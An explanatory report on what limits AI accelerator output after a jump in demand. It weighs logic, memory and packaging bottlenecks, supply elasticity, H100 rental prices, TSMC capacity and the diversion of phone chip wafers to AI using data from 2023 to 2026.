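# What limits the production of AI chips after demand jumps: fabrication and design capacity, or willingness to pay

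## What AI compute is made of, and what could limit its production

AI compute is the calculating capacity that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips: processors for this one kind of work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A few companies design these chips, and a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all of them, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the hardware and economics of AI.)

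Suppose buyers suddenly want to spend four times as much on AI chips as they did last year, which economists call a demand shock. If factories could meet the demand just by running longer hours, buyers would soon get about four times as many chips. If they could not raise output at all, buyers would get the same number of chips at four times the price. The real response falls somewhere in between and depends on how long manufacturers have to respond.

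Output was already growing before the imagined demand shock. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that pace, output would quadruple in a year and a half even without the shock. The extra spending therefore accounts only for chips beyond that trend, which itself already reflects several years of rising spending.

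### From a design to a data centre

By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 accelerator brought in most of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). To make one, Nvidia's engineers first lay out the circuits with specialised software. Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for this software, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how few firms or countries control each step of the AI supply chain. Akimitsu also puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at about 86 percent. Nvidia's main American rivals are AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI notes that Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and that Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

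The design then goes to TSMC, which prints it onto a logic wafer, a silicon disc that holds many copies of the processor. TSMC does this in a fab, a factory with its machines in a dust-free cleanroom. It then cuts the finished wafer into separate processors called dies. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node. Nvidia's current chips use a node in TSMC's 5-nanometre family, and its next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre node, N3. TSMC has roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity at these advanced nodes. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines for it.

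SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another so that data can reach the processor quickly. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice the 141 gigabytes on its earlier H200. At a packaging plant, TSMC places the memory beside the logic die on a thin silicon wiring layer. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. It is needed because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and the memory.

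Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell mount the finished accelerators in machines with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, which the owners then install in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the buyer's total cost, including servers and data centres, is much larger than the price of the chips. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has capital costs of $35 billion and computing power equal to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about $50,000 per "H100-equivalent", the usual unit for adding up chips of different strengths.

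Logic, memory and packaging are the inputs to watch, because an accelerator needs a set amount of each and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another:

accelerators produced = the smallest of (logic supply ÷ logic per chip), (memory supply ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip)

It therefore matters how much of each input the AI industry already uses. Epoch AI estimated what share of the world supply of each input went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025, and in a separate analysis worked out how much each input contributes to the component cost of their chips.

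| Input | Makers | Share of 2025 world supply used by the four designers | Share of component cost, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | TSMC, about 90% | about 12% | 13–14% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, about 90% | over 90% | 15% |

(The remaining 9 percent or so of component cost is auxiliary parts.)

AI chip designers had almost no buyers outside AI left to outbid for memory and packaging. If Nvidia got more, Google or AMD got less, and total output could rise only when the makers added capacity. Most of the logic supply was going into phones, computers and networking equipment, so AI designers could increase their share by paying more, and they could afford to. Akimitsu uses a standard result from the theory of costs, that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by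 that percentage times the input's share of cost. If each chip uses fixed amounts of its inputs, this also holds for large price rises. Doubling the price of logic dies would raise an accelerator's component cost by only 13 or 14 percent, while doubling memory prices would raise it by 63 percent. A rich buyer of logic should therefore worry much more about running out of wafers to bid for than about their price.

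The scarcest input to AI chips has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory after that, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. Epoch AI also expects logic supply to tighten as chips like Rubin move to the N3 process. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to 2023 and already counts logic wafers among the tightest constraints of 2026. The two may date the packaging shortage differently partly because Epoch AI's series starts in 2024.

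### Effective compute, and why the price of a FLOP moves

More chips are one way to get more capable AI systems, and better algorithms are another. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The definition here comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 work on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. In the summary that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published, he writes the effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

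effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP per dollar is the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys. "Software" is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. For example, if 2025 methods get as much from one FLOP as 2020 methods got from ten, software has risen tenfold. The growth rates of the terms add because the terms are multiplied together.

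FLOP per dollar and dollars spent can be projected separately, the first from its historical trend and the second from what investors seem likely to choose, only while buyers can spend more without changing the price of chips. Let *N* be the number of chips sold, *P* the price of a chip, and *F* the FLOP that a chip performs over its life. Dollars spent are then *P* × *N* and FLOP per dollar is *F* ÷ *P*, so the price cancels when they are multiplied, leaving *F* × *N*. More spending therefore adds to physical compute only to the extent that it leads to better chips (higher *F*) or more of them (higher *N*).

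If chip sales go up by 60 percent in the earlier example of a fourfold rise in spending, the average price must rise 2.5-fold, so FLOP per dollar falls to 40 percent of its old level. A forecast that held FLOP per dollar fixed would be for four times the compute, but buyers would have only 1.6 times as much. The identity still holds, but the forecast is wrong because the identity's terms do not move independently.

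In a footnote to his full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson allows that heavy demand could push chip prices back up. He says that he has not analysed the size of the effect, and that "it will depend on how quickly chip production can be increased to meet demand". He sets bid-up prices aside in his estimates by reading "dollars on FLOP globally" as roughly the number of chips in the world (*N*) and "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip (*F*). This is sensible, but it means that his "dollars" are no longer a forecast of what anyone will pay.

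The amount of compute shipped can also grow faster than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom delivered about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power delivered doubled. The difference came from the move to a more powerful chip.

### Yearly output, the installed stock and one training run

Fabs limit how many chips the world makes in a year, but AI developers use the whole installed stock, which includes chips from earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and that the compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. Ignoring retired chips, the stock triples when additions equal twice its opening size. If output then stayed flat, the stock would still grow by two thirds the following year. If output quadrupled, the stock would grow to about 3.7 times its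 size. Available compute can therefore keep growing quite rapidly for a while even if production hits a hard limit. Davidson makes the related point that output and stock grow at the same rate only when that rate is steady, and that the stock lags when output accelerates.

A single training run uses only part of the stock, and that part can grow much faster than the whole. So Davidson splits the dollars in his identity into world spending on compute and the fraction of it that goes to the largest run. He guesses that the largest run could realistically use about 10 percent of the FLOP the world's chips could perform in a year, for example if one developer used 30 percent of the chips for four months.

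Actual training runs have been far smaller. The largest that Epoch AI lists in an overview of its findings is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The world's stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so that stock could perform nearly 5×10²⁹ in a year. The Grok 4 run equals roughly 0.1 percent of that. The comparison is crude, because the stock was smaller while xAI trained the model and newer models have probably used more compute. Even so, 0.1 percent is far below 10 percent.

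One company's experience can mislead about the market, because a single buyer with enough money can increase its share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. When demand jumps for all buyers at once, the total computing power they can add depends on production.

### Whether money or factories set the pace

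On one view, spending determines how fast chip production grows. If AI firms commit to large orders at good prices, manufacturers will find capacity, build more of it and hire the people to run it, and any shortage mostly means that the money arrived recently. Forecasters often assume this without stating it. *Bio Anchors*, the earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra on which Davidson built, projected spending on the largest training run and separately extended the past trend in FLOP per dollar, so a surge in spending did not change that trend.

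There is evidence that AI chip production is limited by spending, meaning that more money mostly brings more chips. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. Epoch AI also notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to go in them.

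The opposing view is that fabs and chip designs limit how fast production can grow, because money can do little to shorten the time they take. Davidson expects that once governments and large companies recognise what AI could earn, the world's total FLOP will depend on how fast the industry can design and manufacture better chips, rather than on willingness to pay. CNAS finds something close to this in 2026. By its account, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and long-term contracts tie up so much production that some buyers cannot get more at any price. When supply is limited in this way, more money mostly raises prices.

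CNAS supports its case by quoting many executives who say they cannot get enough chips. These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a buyer who complains of a shortage usually means a shortage at the current price, and few of the executives say what they would pay for more. The refused orders and the contrast between inputs are stronger evidence. TSMC could multiply its packaging capacity in two years, but making more logic and memory requires new cleanrooms, which CNAS names as a main reason why logic and memory output cannot respond quickly to a surge in demand.

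Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides considering different lengths of time. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before, so for the first few months after a shock, higher spending mainly affects who gets the chips already in production. Over the following year, manufacturers can reassign lines from other products, if any are left. New fabs take years, but once they open, supply can catch up with a single jump in demand, as CNAS itself expects. Davidson's claim would still hold, because he is considering demand that keeps rising as AI systems earn more. If new fabs took four years to meet a fourfold increase in demand, and buyers wanted another fourfold increase by the time they opened, supply would still be behind.

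## How to tell which limit binds, and what prices and output have shown since 2022

Economists describe how strongly producers respond to higher prices with the supply elasticity, which is the percentage rise in output that follows a one percent rise in price, over a stated period. A short calculation shows how much depends on it. Let *P* be the price of a unit of AI compute and *Q* the amount manufacturers sell in a year, both equal to 1 before the demand shock. Suppose buyers have a fixed sum *A* to spend, so they buy *A* ÷ *P*. Manufacturers supply *P* raised to the power *e*, where *e* is the supply elasticity. Supply equals demand when

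A ÷ P = P^e, which gives P = A^(1/(1+e)) and Q = A^(e/(1+e))

If *A* rises from 1 to 4, the outcome depends on *e* as follows:

| Supply elasticity (*e*) | Price | Output | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 times | 1.26 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |

With an elasticity of 0.2, the market is supply-limited because most of the extra money goes into higher prices. At 3, it is spending-limited because most of the extra money buys more compute. The earlier example, in which chip sales rose by 60 percent, has an elasticity of 0.5.

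Spending rises fourfold at each of these elasticities, so a fourfold rise in Nvidia's revenue or in cloud companies' spending would fit any of them. The increase is exactly the same in each case because the calculation assumes a fixed budget. If buyers were less sensitive to price, spending would rise more when supply was tight, but an observer who didn't know how far demand had moved still couldn't tell which elasticity applied, and would have to look at price and output separately.

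### What a supply limit looks like

The most useful price for telling which limit binds is the rent on an old chip. An H100 that Nvidia sold in 2023 can do the same work in 2026, so improvements to the chip itself cannot explain a change in its rent. The rent normally falls because newer chips do more per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 (a B300 paired with an Nvidia CPU) offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the end of 2025. If customers could get as many GB300s as they wanted, the owner of an H100 would have to cut its rent by more than half to keep those customers, ignoring electricity and the effort of switching. If the rent rises instead, customers probably cannot get enough of the newer chips.

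Profit margins are harder to interpret. When output cannot grow, the price rises above the cost of production and some company in the supply chain keeps the difference. But a seller with few rivals can earn a high margin even with idle factories. In the textbook case, a monopolist with spare capacity sets a margin of 1 ÷ *d*, where *d* is the percentage by which its sales fall when it raises its price by one percent. A *d* of 1.33 gives a 75 percent margin. A margin that rises when demand jumps is therefore better evidence of a supply limit than one that is always high.

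A supply limit also means that at least one stage of production is running at full capacity, though other stages may have idle machines.

A seller that keeps its price below the level at which supply would meet demand has to ration its output in some other way, so it refuses orders or takes longer to deliver. The calculation above leaves this out because its price always rises far enough to balance supply and demand. When sellers ration, their prices understate the shortage, and an elasticity calculated from those prices comes out too high. Order books, by contrast, can overstate the shortage. According to CNAS, customers double-booked chips in the shortages after the COVID-19 pandemic, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders ended up with excess capacity.

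### The first surge, in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips then rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth, in 2025 dollars. This is roughly the fourfold rise in the worked example, and it took nine months. The computing power sold also rose about fourfold, so its average price hardly changed. Taken at face value, these figures imply a supply elasticity far above 3.

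The 2023 price and sales figures for the H100 should not be taken at face value. Epoch AI applies one price, $30,000, to every H100 sold that year, so its data cannot show a price spike within the year. The H100 was also a new product. Nvidia sold about 32,000 of them in the last quarter of 2022 and about 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI's sales estimates, and sales would have climbed steeply from such a low start even without ChatGPT. Packaging was already limiting production in 2023, so buyers wanted more chips than they received. Output still multiplied within a year, but at a time when a new chip was ready for production and AI used only a small part of the world's advanced logic capacity.

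### Output, revenue and margins since then

In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a single trend to all quarterly sales since 2022 and found that the computing power sold was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It later estimated that growth had slowed within that period, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since then. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect the lull before Nvidia began shipping Rubin.

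Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is about half as much compute as all the chip designers Epoch tracks supplied in the same quarter of 2025, when Epoch's figures for them add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking equipment as well as chips, rose from $15 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to about $115 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA (2025) reported $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 66 percent on the year before. Growth then sped up to 117 percent in the quarter to July 2026, when revenue was $89.0 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Results* (2026). In the latest quarter, to October 2026, data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's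 *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

Comparing revenue with the amount of compute sold helps separate changes in price from changes in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Nvidia sold rose about 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by only two thirds, so its revenue per unit of compute fell by about 40 percent. In the following year, revenue rose 2.1-fold. If Nvidia's compute grew at the industry's 2.5-fold pace, revenue per unit fell by only about 16 percent. This comparison is rough, because Nvidia's compute may have grown faster or slower than the industry's, but it suggests that a larger part of the added spending is going into higher prices or higher costs.

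Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has barely changed. It was 74.6 percent in the quarter to October 2024, 73.4 percent a year later and 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026. Over those two years, data-centre revenue rose about 3.5-fold. If Nvidia had charged whatever a worsening shortage allowed, its margin should have risen, so either it held its prices back or its suppliers raised theirs.

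High-bandwidth memory prices spiked in early 2026, as Epoch AI notes, and memory makes up most of the component cost of an accelerator. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter ending January 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026). If higher memory prices are the reason, the profit from scarcity is moving to memory suppliers, and Nvidia's margin could fall even while the shortage gets worse.

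### The fall and rise of H100 rents

The best-known H100 rental prices are list prices for on-demand use, which a customer can start and stop at will. They are a poor guide to scarcity. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that providers seldom change on-demand prices, so a surge in demand first shows up as sold-out machines. List prices also leave out most GPUs, which are on contracts of six months or more at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis surveys over 100 market participants each month about one-year contracts, where it expects tightening to appear soonest. It also arranges some rentals itself, which gives it good information and a commercial interest in the market.

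Other figures come from companies that sell or advise on computing services. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that on-demand prices fell from a peak of $8 an hour in late 2024 to about $3 a year later, and quotes an index from the data firm Silicon Data that fell much less. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025), since updated, covers late 2026, as does *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), which gives a market median from a price aggregator.

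| Date | Price per H100-hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.85–3.50 | on-demand list price | Crosley |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026 | $5.97 | prepaid block at Amazon | IntuitionLabs |
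| November 2026 | about $3.39 | on-demand median | Narahari |

Only prices of the same kind can be compared. The Silicon Data index fell by 23 percent in the nine months to June 2025. One-year contract rents then rose by 38 percent in the five months to March 2026. The on-demand median for November 2026 is within the range Crosley gave a year earlier, so it shows no rise. This may be because providers rarely change these prices, or because the two sources sampled different providers.

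The fall in rents fits with supply catching up with demand and with Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips after the H100, making the H100 less attractive. The fall is hard to reconcile with an acute general shortage of AI compute. When Nvidia's chief executive said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs were sold out, one-year H100 rents had only just passed their low.

The rise in early 2026 is much stronger evidence of a limit. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though Nvidia had since released chips that did more than twice as much per dollar. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left. The wait for new Blackwell installations stretched into June and July, and customers had already booked all the capacity coming online before August or September.

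Constrained supply also contributed to the rise in H100 rents. The price of ordinary server memory had gone up four- or fivefold in a year, and server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations, leaving less capacity to rent. The rent on an H100 also covers a building and electricity, so a shortage of either would raise it too.

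### Full factories and refused orders

TSMC's N3 lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100 percent since late 2025, according to CNAS. Utilisation can exceed 100 percent because capacity is a planned figure, and TSMC delays maintenance to get more from its machines. It also moves some production steps to other fabs, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), which in March 2026 forecast that N3 would run above 100 percent in the second half of the year. N3 was still in short supply in September, as were N2 and CoWoS packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

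Few AI accelerators used N3 in early 2025, and packaging and memory were the bottlenecks, so the 70 percent figure doesn't mean that AI companies could have had many more chips then. N3 utilisation became informative about AI chip supply only as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's Rubin moved to the node. From then on, AI designers could get more N3 wafers mainly by taking capacity from phone chips.

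TSMC also reportedly refused capacity to Nvidia and Broadcom during this period. Broadcom wanted it for Google's TPUs. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* relays this account from The Information, which cited unnamed sources. Maruccia also reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand.

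Taken literally, Wei's remark implies that actual prices are far below those that would balance the market. If buyers have a fixed budget and want three times what TSMC can make at the current price, that price would have to rise to 2.5 times its current level if the supply elasticity were 0.2, or to three times if output could not rise at all. The true gap is probably smaller, because customers who expect rationing have reason to ask for more than they need. Wei sounded milder in June 2026, when he called supply "a little bit tight", but he also called that year's growth in demand insane and said TSMC could not get enough chipmaking equipment, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

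The refusals show that TSMC was rationing, but not how many more wafers a higher price would have produced. Still, each additional chip would have been so profitable for Nvidia that it could have offered TSMC much more for the wafers. Nvidia reportedly left without them, which suggests that TSMC had few to spare at any price it was prepared to charge. The shortage also seems to have reduced output. CNAS notes that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million TPUs to three million, reportedly for lack of packaging. Broadcom could still ship many more TPUs in the third quarter of that year, because a customer that is refused extra capacity keeps what it has already secured.

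### Why output could triple during a shortage

Factories could be the limit even though the compute sold kept growing 2.5- or threefold a year. A shortage only means that buyers want more than sellers offer at the going price. If buyers would take five times last year's amount at last year's price and manufacturers can deliver three times, output triples and many orders still go unfilled. The growth does rule out the simplest version of a supply limit, in which output stands still until new fabs open.

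The growth might seem to show that supply is elastic, but manufacturers would have sold more compute each year even at constant prices. To allow for this, write supply as

Q = S × P^e

where *S* is the amount that manufacturers would sell at last year's price. From 2024 to 2025, spending on AI chips rose by 63 percent in Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted data, and the performance that a dollar bought rose by 91 percent. Compute therefore rose about 3.1-fold while its price fell by 48 percent. Someone who ignored *S* would get an elasticity of about −1.8, which would mean that manufacturers make more when prices fall.

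If *S* can change, almost any elasticity fits. An elasticity of 0.2 fits if *S* rose about 3.5-fold, and one of 3 fits if it rose about 22-fold. A 22-fold rise in a single year is hard to believe, which counts somewhat against very elastic supply. But nobody has measured *S* separately, and doing so is hard for several reasons.

Better chips account for most of the change in *S* during that year. By Epoch AI's estimates, summed across all designers, the number of chips sold rose only about 20 percent between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the computing power of the average chip rose about 2.4-fold, so the total computing power sold grew 2.9-fold. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips, but factories still had considerably more work to do because each B300 needs far more memory than an H200. Nvidia had designed these chips before buyers placed their 2025 orders, so the higher performance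 was not a response to 2025 prices.

A supply elasticity estimated from one episode also depends partly on how well manufacturers forecast demand. The fabs that limited output in 2026 resulted from investment decisions made several years earlier. If manufacturers foresee a rise in demand, new capacity opens as the orders arrive, so prices stay level and supply looks perfectly elastic. The same rise makes prices jump and supply look rigid if it surprises them.

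Long-term contracts also weaken the link between the price of compute and the amount produced. A rent of $2.35 applied only to customers who signed a one-year contract in March 2026, while AI companies with four- or five-year contracts kept paying the prices they had already agreed. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and capacity from its suppliers grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory deals and expects to fulfil $203 billion of the total in its next fiscal year. Much of the resulting output will come long after the prices that prompted these commitments.

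The surge of early 2026 comes closest to a clean test because it was sudden. Annualised revenue at the AI developer Anthropic rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months, and H100 rents rose by 38 percent. With an elasticity of 3, that price rise would lift output to 2.6 times its previous trend. In Epoch AI's data, however, sales kept to their trend of about 2.5-fold growth a year, or fell a little below it, through the middle of 2026. An elasticity of 0.2 would have added 7 percent to output, and an elasticity of 1 would have added 38 percent. Either increase would be hard to detect, because Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An elasticity of 3 therefore looks far too high over roughly the first half-year, but anything between 0 and 1 remains possible.

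Even this test assumes that chipmakers were offered the higher price. The extra rent went first to the companies that owned the GPUs, and Nvidia's margin did not rise with it. If TSMC was offered much less than 38 percent more for a wafer, the response was weak partly because the incentive was small, and the fabs could have responded more than these figures suggest.

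## Taking fabrication capacity from phones and computers

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use wafers that would otherwise go into phones or computers. A new fab takes years to build, but if TSMC already makes an AI chip, it can start more wafers of that chip whenever another customer gives up its place. The finished accelerators ship about four months later. Paying more therefore raises AI output, even though the total number of wafers stays the same, until AI companies have nearly all the wafers they can use.

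AI companies can outbid almost anyone for logic wafers. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips costs about $50 billion and takes about 55,000 of TSMC's N3 wafers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component estimates puts the price of an N3 wafer at about $20,000, so those wafers would cost about $1.1 billion. If TSMC doubled that price, the gigawatt would cost only about 2 percent more.

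### The shares AI already has

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon already used over 90 percent of the world's packaging and HBM in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that their share of packaging had fallen to 80–85 percent as TSMC expanded, while they used nearly all the HBM made in the second half of the year. Some of that memory would once have gone to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US export controls then closed that market, which could increase the supply available to American designers only once.

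The four designers' share of advanced logic was only about 12 percent in 2025. But Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would use just under 60 percent of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

The two shares measure different things. Epoch AI's is the fraction of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, from any manufacturer, that went into the four designers' accelerators. SemiAnalysis's covers only N3, the node to which nearly all the main accelerator families are moving at the same time, but it also includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI servers need.

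A rough conversion brings the figures closer together. TSMC could make 160,000–175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to supply-chain sources cited by TechNode (2026). That is about 2 million a year, of which AI would use 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world made another 2.4 million wafers in the 5-nanometre family in 2025. If that number stayed the same, AI's N3 wafers would be about 27 percent of the combined total. That share includes server processors and networking chips, which Epoch AI leaves out, but omits Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which still use the 5-nanometre family. AI's share of advanced logic has probably at least doubled since 2025 but has not grown fivefold.

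SemiAnalysis sells access to the models behind its forecasts, so it stands to gain from predicting a dramatic shortage. Its figures for past production look sound, since Epoch AI's separate estimate of TSMC's N3 output, based on revenue, was only 4 to 13 percent higher in each quarter of 2025. But this agreement doesn't validate the 86 percent forecast for 2027, which depends on what TSMC decides and how many phones people buy.

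### What the phone wafers would yield

Chiam and colleagues expected phone chips to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated how many more accelerators TSMC could make by moving some of those wafers to AI. The last column of the table compares the moved wafers with the 1.2 million that AI would already be using.

| Phone wafers moved | Number of wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Increase in AI's N3 wafers |
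|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million | 2% |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million | 9% |

Rounding makes five times as many wafers appear to give seven times as many Rubins. The larger case works out at 6.4 GPUs per wafer, and at that rate the smaller case gives 0.14 million GPUs.

If phone companies gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers, AI's supply would rise by hundreds of thousands of GPUs, an increase of less than a tenth. If they gave up all their N3 wafers, it would rise by 36 percent.

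The extra GPUs also need memory and packaging. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 N3 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, or about three memory wafers for each N3 wafer. The 109,000 N3 wafers in the larger case would need nearly 340,000 memory wafers. Packaging is less of a concern because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, and Chiam and colleagues note that it can send some of the work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor.

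### Turning ordinary memory into HBM

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the working memory that phones and computers also use, so a memory maker can shift wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. Each gigabit of HBM made this way therefore replaces three or four gigabits of ordinary DRAM.

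They also estimated that a 25 percent fall in consumer electronics shipments would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, equal to 7 percent of total DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80 percent of HBM demand. The second percentage overstates how much more HBM the industry could make, because each bit of HBM takes more wafer capacity than a bit of ordinary DRAM. If it takes three times as much, the freed wafers would yield about 27 percent more HBM, and if it takes four times as much, 20 percent more.

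The same figures imply that consumer devices account for about 28 percent of DRAM demand. If people stopped buying phones and computers and memory makers used all the freed wafers for HBM, HBM supply would only about double.

AI companies can use some of the freed DRAM without conversion. Nvidia's new Vera server processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor, and AI companies need more of these processors as well as more GPUs. HBM therefore has to compete with other AI uses for wafers. Memory makers used to have a clear reason to favour HBM, but ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that its profit margins have matched or even passed those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues now think buyers would have to pay more than the contracted price to get additional HBM.

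### Dearer memory and fewer phones

The price of memory has risen enough to drive many consumers out of the market. The market-research firm IDC estimates that memory costs rose by about 350 percent in a year (IT-Online, *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come*, 2026). The increases are getting smaller. TrendForce, another research firm, expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 and by less in each quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Its quarterly ranges for 2027 still add up to a further rise of 8–31 percent.

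Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22 percent lower than a year earlier, a record fall, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Its rival Counterpoint counted a 20 percent drop, as Rojas (2026), in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*, reports. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) gives IDC's December forecast for both phones and PCs:

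| | 2026 shipments | Change | 2027 shipments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.09 billion | −14% | 953 million | −12.6% |
| PCs | 255 million | −13.9% | 227 million | −11.2% |

In March, Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall 10–15 percent in 2026, and that part of their forecast looks accurate. If IDC is right about 2027 as well, phone and PC shipments will both be about a quarter below their 2025 level, so the 25 percent slump will have taken two years. Not all the memory this frees will be extra supply for AI, because memory makers had probably already planned for a fall of 10–15 percent. Forecasts for 2027 also differ widely. Counterpoint expects phone shipments to fall by only 6 percent, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

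The slump has freed fewer N3 wafers, because it has mostly hit cheap phones. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. The phone chips made on N3 are mainly Apple's and the best from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Apple's shipments fell 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while those of Xiaomi, which sells many cheaper phones, fell 29 percent.

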